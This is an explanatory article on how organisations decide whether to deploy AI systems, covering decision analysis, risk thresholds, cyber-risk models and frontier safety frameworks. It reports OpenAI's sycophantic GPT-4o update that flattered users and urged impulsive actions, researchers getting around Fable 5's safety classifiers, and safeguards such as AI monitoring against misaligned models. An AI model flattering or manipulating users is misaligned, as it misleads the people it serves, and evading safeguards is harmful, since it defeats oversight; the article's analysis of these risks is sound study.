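# How to decide how far to trust or deploy an AI system

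## What is being decided, and the two ways to be wrong

A deployment decision is a choice about whether to put an AI system to use, where, and on what terms. A hospital makes one when it lets software read scans, and so does a developer such as OpenAI when it releases a new model to the public. Individuals make a smaller version of the same choice when they decide whether to act on a chatbot's answer or check it first. Some of the methods for making these decisions come from fields such as statistics and safety engineering. AI companies and governments have developed others since about 2023, mostly for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In a structured decision process, someone sets out before choosing which options are open, what evidence and whose interests count, and who decides.

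### The options and the parts of a decision

An organisation can withhold an AI system, try it on a small scale, restrict it to certain users or tasks, or release it fully, and it can later widen or withdraw what it has allowed. The German insurer Allianz uses several of these options at once. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims in its German pet insurance business fully automatically in 2025. In Australia it uses AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own, for claims over spoiled food, which arrive in large numbers after natural catastrophes. In 95% of those cases the claim is for no more than 500 Australian dollars, so a single mistake usually costs little. Allianz reports that claims below that sum now take less than a day instead of about seven. In Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says*,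 the company's chief transformation officer, Maria Janssen, said the narrow scope was intentional. Allianz is now considering using AI agents for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage assessments.

Withdrawing an AI system is often harder than it sounds. A firm can switch off an AI claims agent in an afternoon, but customers will already have received its wrong refusals. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

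Any decision about how far to trust or deploy an AI system has six parts: the options; the uncertain facts, such as how often the system fails on unusual cases; the values, meaning which gains and losses count and how heavily; the evidence about those facts; the decider; and a review date. Most of these appear in guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose voluntary framework for managing AI risk many organisations use as a checklist. The section of NIST's playbook on acting on risks, *Manage*, starts from the possibility that AI is the wrong tool for the job and tells organisations to consider alternatives that don't use it. It also tells them to weigh risks against benefits, record the risks that remain after safeguards, and name who will maintain and re-verify the system. Review has to be regular because performance drifts once a system is in use.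 The framework, which NIST is revising, adds that "a broad set of interested parties" should inform the decision.

Suppose a manager reports that the pilot went well and proposes to roll the system out. The manager has presented one option and a little evidence, but hasn't said what else the firm could do with the money, what kind of failure the pilot was too short to catch, whose losses count if the system fails, or who will check on it in six months. The manager may have good answers, but colleagues can't challenge them without hearing them, and if the roll-out goes badly, nobody will be able to tell which assumption was wrong.

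In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles and have an AI voice bot take the calls. By August it had reversed the decision, and it told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank had claimed that the bot reduced the number of calls, but in TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* the Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. Outsiders cannot know who was right about the number of calls or what the bank's assessment contained, but anyone with the call logs could have settled the dispute over call numbers. The reversal came after weeks of union pressure. If the bank had written down beforehand what call volume would justify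 the cuts, and when it would check, it could have found the error on its own schedule.

### Trust and reliance, model and system

People's reliance on an AI system can differ from their trust in it. The usual distinction comes from the automation researchers Lee and See, who define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look for health information with chatbots, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affect how far people rely on an AI system but not how much they trust it. People may also have to rely on a system they distrust, as when a nurse uses a triage tool because the hospital has no other.

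For a decision, reliance matters more than trust, and the aim is the right amount of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a strict definition, under which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. On this definition, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but is only complying, not relying appropriately. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure any of this. Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed studies with objective metrics for appropriate reliance among 729 search results.

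The definition suits a doctor who reads one recommendation at a time. It suits an organisation that automates a task less well, because the savings come from giving up most of the case-by-case judgement. Such an organisation's reliance is well placed when it matches how dependable the system is for the task, both across all cases and in the rare bad ones.

Some philosophers draw a different line, between relying on someone and trusting them. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes an account in which relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging what they ought to do. The paper points out that an AI system has no goodwill towards a patient and no motive to act in the patient's interest. If trust between people requires such motives, then it is a mistake to trust software in this sense, however dependable it may be. This argument doesn't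 affect the case for using the software, but it suggests that a patient's trust, if it is appropriate at all, belongs to the people who chose the system and vouch for it.

The decision also depends on exactly what an organisation relies on. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The system also includes everything around the model, such as its instructions, the tools and data it can reach, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the people who check its work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company released one model as two products on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners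 for defensive cybersecurity. Whether the release was safe therefore depends on which system is meant and who can use it. US federal rules apply similar reasoning to government agencies. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), agencies judge whether a use of AI is high-impact by what they do with the outputs, whatever the underlying technology, and must stop using systems that do not meet the required practices.

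Developers also use their own systems, often before anyone else does. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment opens the system to customers or the public. The internal version often has weaker safeguards, because its users are employees. It often has wider powers too, and may be able to change experimental code, start training runs or call on other AI systems, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do. Outsiders also see far less of it, because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers to test it.

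*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the companies that build the most advanced future systems will use them internally first. If so, a decision process that starts at the public launch starts late. Internal systems also lack the launch dates that force a company to stop and decide. As Kwon and Casper note, a company can keep retraining such a system and connecting it to new tools with no natural checkpoint, so someone has to set a review date deliberately.

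### False acceptance and false rejection

Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system can wrongly deploy it, which is a false acceptance, or wrongly hold it back, which is a false rejection.

OpenAI has documented a false acceptance of its own in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that evaluations, which are designed tests of what a system can do or tends to do, generally looked good before launch, and that a trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the positive signals from users.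 It later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The small trial failed for a reason that could affect other trials. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the trial partly by whether users liked the result. People tend to like agreement, so the trial was poorly suited to exposing the fault.

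Clear examples of false rejection are harder to find, but Fable 5 may be one. On 12 June 2026, three days after its release, the US government applied export controls to both new Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By Anthropic's account, several less capable models could find the same software weaknesses that the researchers had got Fable 5 to find. If that is right, the withdrawal added very little safety while depriving users of a valuable tool.

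One reason to hesitate is that the account comes from the company that had lost the use of its flagship product. Another is that Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so the system that returned on 1 July was somewhat different from the one taken offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also called the outcome a fragile truce, which falls well short of the government admitting it had erred.

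One reason for the shortage of examples is that a false rejection leaves little evidence. A bad system in use produces complaints and sometimes lawsuits. When a good system is rejected, the people it would have helped usually never learn of it, and the decider gets no sign of having been too strict. Often the only party that objects is the seller. When OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected US-based partners in June 2026, the company objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders". The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reported the objection alongside the company's plans to list its shares. The harm from withholding a system can be real even when the seller has a commercial motive for pointing it out, but that motive is a reason for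 a decider to want someone else's estimate of the harm.

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. With the same evidence, a decider can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common, so someone has to judge how much worse one is than the other. The same tradeoff applies to each request that Fable 5's classifiers screen. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it accepted that this would frustrate users. The new classifier flags even more harmless requests during routine coding.

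### An insurer's choice

An invented example makes the trade concrete. An insurer may let an AI agent settle small claims. The agent could be sound, meaning that it makes only the scattered mistakes that any claims department makes. Or it could have a hidden systematic fault, such as misreading one clause in a common policy, and repeat the same error across thousands of claims before anyone notices. The insurer puts the chance of such a fault at 15%. It has three options, with these results in millions of euros a year:

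| Option | Agent is sound (85%) | Agent has a hidden systematic fault (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | +4 | −36 |
| Limited trial | +1 | −3 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 |

Fully deploying a faulty agent is a false acceptance, and it costs the insurer 36 million. Rejecting a sound agent is a false rejection, and it costs the insurer the 4 million it would have earned, a loss that will never appear in its accounts. A limited trial reduces both losses. The insurer can lose at most 3 million, and if the agent is sound, the insurer gives up 3 million of the 4 million it could have earned.

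The table covers only some of the six parts. It counts only the insurer's money, so the harm to a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses is included only to the extent that it costs the company something. It leaves out who makes the decision and when it will be reviewed. The 15% is the insurer's estimate, and a sceptical director could reasonably ask where it came from.

People disagree about what should justify the insurer's decision. One approach is to weight each gain and loss by its probability and choose the option with the best total. Many developers of frontier models prefer to set thresholds in advance, levels of ability or risk at which they must add safeguards or stop. Safety engineers ask for a safety case, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, break down into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence,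 and an argument that links the two. Planners who doubt that anyone can defend a figure like 15% look for a choice with tolerable results in many different futures, and they widen access in steps so that they can still reverse the decision. Others think the public, not the insurer, should judge how much risk is acceptable, since the public has to live with it.

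## Weighing expected benefits against expected harms

Decision analysis is a method for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker assigns a probability and a value to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. The total is the option's expected value, the average value it would produce if the same choice came up many times. In the simplest version, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected value.

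Decision analysis grew partly out of dissatisfaction with statistics. Raiffa (2002), one of its founders, recalled gradually becoming disillusioned with the classical statistics he taught at Columbia University, where the basic courses dealt mostly with drawing conclusions about the world from data. An insurer or a hospital also has to decide how to act on those conclusions. In *Decision Analysis*, Keeney (1982) explained the method to readers outside the field and called it "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex to handle informally.

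### Beliefs and values

The best argument for decision analysis is that it separates what people believe from what they want. When a director calls the insurer's claims agent too risky, she may mean that the agent probably has a hidden fault, or that a fault would be terrible even if unlikely. More testing could change her mind in the first case but not in the second. An engineer who has tested the agent can estimate the chance of a fault, but has no special authority on how much a wrongly refused claim should count. If the insurer writes down the probability and the loss as separate numbers, colleagues can challenge each one with the right kind of argument.

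The events need clear definitions too. Ronald Howard, whom INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026) describes as a founder of the field, used a "clarity test" for this and discussed it in a 1988 article, *Decision Analysis*. In its usual form, the test is whether someone who could see the future would be able to tell if the event had happened without asking what the words meant. "A hidden systematic fault" fails the test, but "the same misreading in more than 500 claims within a year" passes. Two directors who estimate the probability of the second event are at least estimating the same thing.

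### Solving the insurer's problem

Let p be the chance that the insurer's agent has a hidden fault. With the gains and losses already set out, the expected value of full deployment, in millions of euros a year, is 4(1 − p) − 36p, or 4 − 40p. The expected value of the trial is (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, and that of not deploying is zero whatever p is.

Full deployment and the trial are equally good when 4 − 40p = 1 − 4p, which happens at p = 8.3%. The trial and no deployment are equally good when 1 − 4p = 0, at p = 25%. The insurer should therefore deploy fully if the chance of a fault is below 8.3%, run the trial between 8.3% and 25%, and withhold the agent above 25%.

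| Chance of a fault | Full deployment | Limited trial | No deployment | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.0 | +0.8 | 0 | Full deployment |
| 15% | −2.0 | +0.4 | 0 | Limited trial |
| 30% | −8.0 | −0.2 | 0 | No deployment |

If the chance that the agent is faulty is 15%, as the insurer estimates, the trial has the highest expected value, at 0.40 million. Full deployment would lose 2 million on average, even though the agent is probably sound. The agent is almost six times as likely to be sound as faulty, but the loss from a faulty agent is nine times the gain from a sound one.

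The calculation also shows which disagreements matter. If one director puts the chance of a fault at 10% and another at 20%, they don't need to resolve the difference, because both should vote for the trial. If one says 5% and the other 15%, the choice depends on who is right, so the insurer should focus on finding out whether the chance is above or below 8.3%.

The table simplifies in two ways that could change the answer. It leaves out what the insurer would learn from a trial, so it undervalues the trial. It also treats a loss of 36 million as 36 times as bad as a loss of 1 million, which is wrong for a small company that the larger loss would bankrupt. To correct for this, decision analysts replace money with utility, a scale on which ruinous losses count for more than their cash value. Judging the losses differently would change both thresholds.

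### What a test is worth

Suppose the insurer can first test the agent on old claims with known correct outcomes. The test catches 80% of faulty agents and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. Of 1,000 agents like this one, 150 would be faulty and 850 would be sound.

| Test result | Sound agents | Faulty agents | Share that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 765 | 30 | 3.8% |
| Fail | 85 | 120 | 58.5% |

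If the agent passes, the chance that it is faulty falls from 15% to 3.8%, below the 8.3% threshold, so the insurer should deploy it fully. If it fails, the chance rises to 58.5%, so the insurer should withhold it. More than 40% of the agents that fail are sound, but the insurer accepts rejecting them because deploying the faulty ones would cost far more.

The insurer now earns 4 million in the 76.5% of cases where a sound agent passes and loses 36 million in the 3% where a faulty one does, for an expected gain of 3.06 − 1.08 = 1.98 million. Without the test, the best option was worth 0.40 million. The difference of 1.58 million is the test's value of information, and it is the most the insurer should pay for the test. A perfect test would be worth 3 million, so the insurer should never spend more than that on testing.

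Information has this kind of value only if it could change the choice. If the insurer's estimate of the chance of a fault had started at 1%, a failed test would raise it only to 7.5%, and the insurer would still deploy fully. If the estimate had started above 60%, it would stay above 25% even after a pass, and the insurer would still withhold the agent. The test is worth paying for only when the starting estimate is between about 1.1% and 60%. For the same reason, a pilot has no value as evidence to a company that has already committed to the roll-out.

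The test's value also depends heavily on how many faulty agents it catches. If it caught only half, a pass would leave the chance of a fault at 8.9%, slightly too high for full deployment. The insurer would run the trial instead, and the test's value would drop from 1.58 million to 0.14 million. The insurer therefore needs to estimate how often its test misses a fault, which is often harder than getting the test result.

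### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a disease before they can be sure the patient has it. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how sure a doctor needs to be. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is higher than the treatment threshold, H / (B + H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

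The insurer's choice between full deployment and none has the same form. Deploying a sound agent gains 4 million and deploying a faulty one loses 36 million, so full deployment is better than none only if the chance that the agent is sound is above 36 / (4 + 36), or 90%, which means the chance of a fault is below 10%. Adding the option of a trial lowers this limit to 8.3%, because full deployment must then also be better than the trial, which earns something too.

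Pauker and Kassirer added diagnostic tests in 1980, which produced two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two. The insurer's 1.1% and 60% are thresholds of this kind for a free test, and the range between them shrinks as the test becomes more expensive or harmful.

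In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned the treatment threshold into a way of judging prediction models, which they called decision curve analysis. Hospitals can use it to decide whether an AI tool would do more good than harm. Vickers and Elkin's starting point was that a doctor's threshold already contains a value judgement. A doctor who would order a biopsy once the risk of cancer reaches 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Their formula uses this exchange rate to put both kinds of result on one scale:

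net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × pt / (1 − pt)

Here n is the number of patients and pt is the threshold probability. True positives are patients the tool flags who have the disease, and false positives are patients it flags who don't. At a threshold of 10%, the last fraction is one ninth, so nine unnecessary biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer.

A hypothetical hospital is considering an AI tool for reading scans. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. The tool flags 80 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 patients without cancer, and doctors would order a biopsy for everyone it flags. The hospital can compare this policy with ordering a biopsy for everyone or for no one.

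| Threshold | Follow the tool | Biopsy for everyone | Biopsy for nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.070 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.010 | −0.800 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, the tool's net benefit of 0.070 is equivalent to finding 70 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. At 2%, a missed cancer matters so much that giving everyone a biopsy is slightly better than relying on the tool, which misses 20 cancers. At 50%, using the tool does more harm than good. A decision curve plots net benefit across all the thresholds that doctors might reasonably hold. This tool is the best choice at thresholds between about 2.4% and 47%.

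The tool makes the same errors at every threshold, so the vendor's accuracy figures aren't enough to decide whether the hospital should deploy it. They aren't enough for another hospital either. At a screening clinic where 10 in 1,000 patients have cancer, a tool with the same error rates would flag 8 of them and 99 healthy people. At the 10% threshold its net benefit would be −0.003, so the clinic would do better without it. Net benefit also leaves out the price of the tool and the time doctors spend on it, which a hospital has to weigh separately.

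### Risk thresholds for frontier models

A developer considering whether to release a frontier model has much worse figures than the hospital. The gains go to millions of users in ways that nobody records, and the possible losses include disasters that have never happened. Regulators of other dangerous technologies often simplify such choices by setting a limit on harm in advance. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed doing the same for AI, using limits on estimated risk stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

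Aviation and nuclear power offer models for setting limits on AI risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries allow an activity only if operators keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

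A risk threshold covers only harm, but benefits matter when someone sets it, since larger benefits can justify a looser limit. Koessler and colleagues point out that accounting for benefits is especially hard for AI. Maritime regulators estimated an industry's benefits from its revenue, but an AI developer's revenue may not reflect benefits such as a fundamental scientific advance.

Risk limits have real advantages once someone has set them. A developer can state the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it reduces the most harm. Setting a limit in advance also prevents the developer from seeing a risk estimate first and then deciding that it is acceptable. The developer can still choose its own safeguards, as long as they bring the risk below the limit.

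The way a risk limit is defined can change what it permits. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit how much an AI system increases the risk. They would measure that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the increase must be measured against a baseline, and developers may disagree about whether the baseline should include their competitors' models. If each developer includes the risk it expects others to create, its own contribution looks small, and all of them can behave recklessly while staying within their limits.

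Koessler and colleagues don't think developers should let risk thresholds decide a release yet, because the risk estimates are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might attack and how. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger safeguards agreed beforehand. A developer would work out how capable a model must be before the estimated risk passes the risk threshold, and then test for that capability. Crossing a risk threshold could also prompt the developer to notify its board or run more tests, without settling the release decision.

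The estimates were still a problem two years later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reported no consensus on what the state of the art is.

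### From capability to harm

A model's score on a hacking test measures an ability, not the harm that ability could cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a risk scenario as a sequence of causal steps that links a hazard, such as a dangerous ability, to an actual harm. A quantitative risk model multiplies the numbers assigned to each step.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models for cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The total is $20 million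 a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 25 and the success rate to 8%, the total rises to $48 million, which is 2.4 times as much even though no single factor has doubled.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code there. Its chance of success is therefore the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps worked. If any necessary step has only a 1% chance, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however much AI helps with the other steps. Alternative routes raise the chance of success, so an attacker with two independent ways into a network, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 19% chance that at least one works.

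To estimate how AI changes the factors, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how real attacks would be affected if an AI system could solve tasks of increasing difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. The experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm, discussed their differences, and estimated again. Because this took so much work, the researchers used a language model, prompted to play five different experts, to make estimates for all nine scenarios.

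Access to the best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The expected damage fell in those two partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which pulled the averages down, so some of the fall is probably an artifact of the method.

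On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these estimates together, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The size of that gap supports Murray and colleagues' advice against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures also quickly became dated. The best system in the study solved 55% of the tasks on the Cybench benchmark, and by July 2026 the top score had reached about 93%.

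In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), who reported the newer score, brought the approach closer to an actual release decision. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. They then estimated that harm would rise by 67.9 billion dollars a year if the public could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. They compared this with a reference of 1 billion dollars, taken from a California law that defines catastrophic risk partly by damage above that amount. The comparison is loose because the law refers to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

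The calculation also includes the choice of who gets access. To stay below the reference, safeguards would have to cut harmful use of such a model to about 1.5% of what open public access would allow. On these figures, only use inside the developer's organisation clearly meets that target. Release to vetted customers might meet it, but only if independent audits showed that the vetting and monitoring worked.

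Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and describe the result as an illustration. Their conclusion about public access is still more robust than the figure of 67.9 billion dollars. With the lowest estimate of the cost of cybercrime, the extra harm would be about 13.6 billion dollars. At the central estimate, 18.25 billion would remain even if AI helped defenders enough to cancel all the extra harm from phishing and other common crimes. The conclusion would reverse only if the total were about 68 times too high. That could happen if the assumed effect of AI on attackers is badly wrong, because the total is a product of several factors and their errors multiply.

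For a decision about release, the estimate's larger gap is that it omits all benefits, including the help that the same model would give to people who repair software. It can support a claim that public access exceeds a limit on harm, but it can't show that withholding the model is better on balance, because it leaves out the harm from withholding it.

Expected harm is even harder to estimate for biological weapons. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), Anterola and colleagues propose a score for AI models that is meant to be analogous to expected casualties per incident. But when they applied their method to biological risks, they found too little evidence to support a number. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can supply knowledge, while several stages of making a weapon depend on physical work and practical skill that the tests don't measure.

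Jackson and colleagues report that most current models also assume that their inputs are independent of each other, and that this assumption is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be linked. For example, if two steps of an attack each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that both succeed is 1%. If the same skill decides both, so that anyone who manages one manages the other, the chance is 10%.

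### False precision

Critics object that such estimates look like measurements but are mostly assumptions. A figure of 67.9 billion has three significant digits, but the cybercrime estimate behind it spans a factor of ten. Worse, a company that wants to release a model can adjust uncertain inputs until it gets the answer it likes. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that such a result would come "with an added veneer of plausibility".

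This worry is older than AI. In *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, Howard (1980) discussed the criticism that breaking a decision into parts can push out "soft" or "fragile" considerations. The insurer's table, which counts only the company's money, is an example. Howard also discussed the fear that a careful analysis can make a decision with bad values look legitimate. He still judged decision analysis the most effective method anyone had proposed, though he was hardly neutral as one of its founders.

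The usual reply is that people who refuse to state an estimate still act on one. Suppose a director of the insurer votes for full deployment and says nobody can put a number on the chance of a fault. If he accepts the gains and losses in the table, his vote makes sense only if he believes the chance is below 8.3%. His colleagues can't question that belief, because he hasn't stated it. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about AI developers, which accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down.

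This is a good answer to someone who wants to decide without estimating anything, but it doesn't show that the insurer has grounds for choosing 15% over 5% or 30%, and those three figures lead to three different choices. The insurer should therefore work with a range. If everyone agrees that the chance of a fault lies between 10% and 20%, the trial is the best choice across the whole range, and a more exact figure wouldn't change that. If the insurer can honestly say only that the chance lies between 5% and 30%, using 15% hides the fact that the choice rests on a guess. The insurer then has reason to pay for a test or use a rule that needs no probabilities. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* similarly says that a model only has to be good enough to resolve the decider's problem.

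Stating numbers also makes it easier to see where people disagree. The experts in Murray and colleagues' study differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Even so, anyone trying to narrow the estimate would know to look for better data on attackers first. According to Jackson and colleagues, building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals assumptions, missing evidence and the steps an attack depends on.

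A company could still choose inputs that produce the answer it wants. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to bring in outside assessors who each estimate a single step. For a biological attack, one assessor would judge how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. An assessor who sees only one step would find it much harder to steer the total towards a particular answer.

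## Fixing thresholds in advance

A company that estimates the risk of a model it has already built knows which estimate would let it release the model, and may be tempted to reach that estimate. Many AI developers try to limit this temptation by writing a rule before they know the result. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, the developer will delay the model until certain safeguards are in place.

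METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies for managing severe risks. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

### The case for deciding early

Holden Karnofsky, a prominent advocate of these commitments, argued in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that they let companies prepare for a danger without slowing down before it appears. People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will be able to help someone build a biological weapon can still agree on what a developer should do if it can.

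The insurer considering a claims agent could use the same approach. Without a test, a director who puts the chance of a hidden fault at 5% would vote for full deployment, and one who puts it at 20% would vote for a trial. They could instead agree in advance to test the agent on old claims, deploy it fully if it passes and withhold it if it fails. With the same gains, losses and error rates as before, that rule is the best policy for any starting estimate between about 4% and 29%, so both directors can support it without settling their disagreement.

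They still need some probabilities, such as how often the test catches a faulty agent. If it caught only half of them instead of 80%, the range would shrink to between about 6% and 14%, and neither director's estimate would fall inside it. A threshold can let people avoid arguing about how likely the danger is, but only if they trust the test.

A rule fixed in advance also makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss. If OpenAI had decided beforehand that doubts among its expert testers would delay a launch, it would have had to hold back the sycophantic GPT-4o update or break its own rule. But a company can't set a threshold for a fault it doesn't test for, and OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy.

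When a company publishes its rule, a government can see which results would lead the company to restrict a model, and an employee who sees managers ignore such a result can point to the text. The thresholds also help the company plan. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), work on safeguards starts when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

### From threat to safeguard

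A developer starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

The developer then works out which capabilities would make the threat serious. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each area: a model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented one. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could.

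The fixed date keeps competitors' newer models out of the baseline, which avoids the problem that Koessler and colleagues raised. But the problem returns later, because OpenAI considers other companies' models when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI next chooses scores on automated tests that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and gives it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could achieve. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may find better ways to use it after release. After these tests, experts can investigate more closely.

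Because tests can underestimate a model, a developer needs a safety margin. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This leads to more false rejections but fewer false acceptances.

A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Safeguards against malicious users include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, and limiting who can use it. Other safeguards guard against misalignment, meaning that the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for, and include restricting the model's permissions and having other AI systems monitor it. For each safeguard, OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure of effectiveness and a threshold the safeguard must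 meet.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and can act without the group.

OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

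### How the frameworks differ

Google DeepMind also bases its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, on what a model can do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the latest version of the framework, describes a new, lower set called tracked capability levels. These trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. The update also raises the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups.

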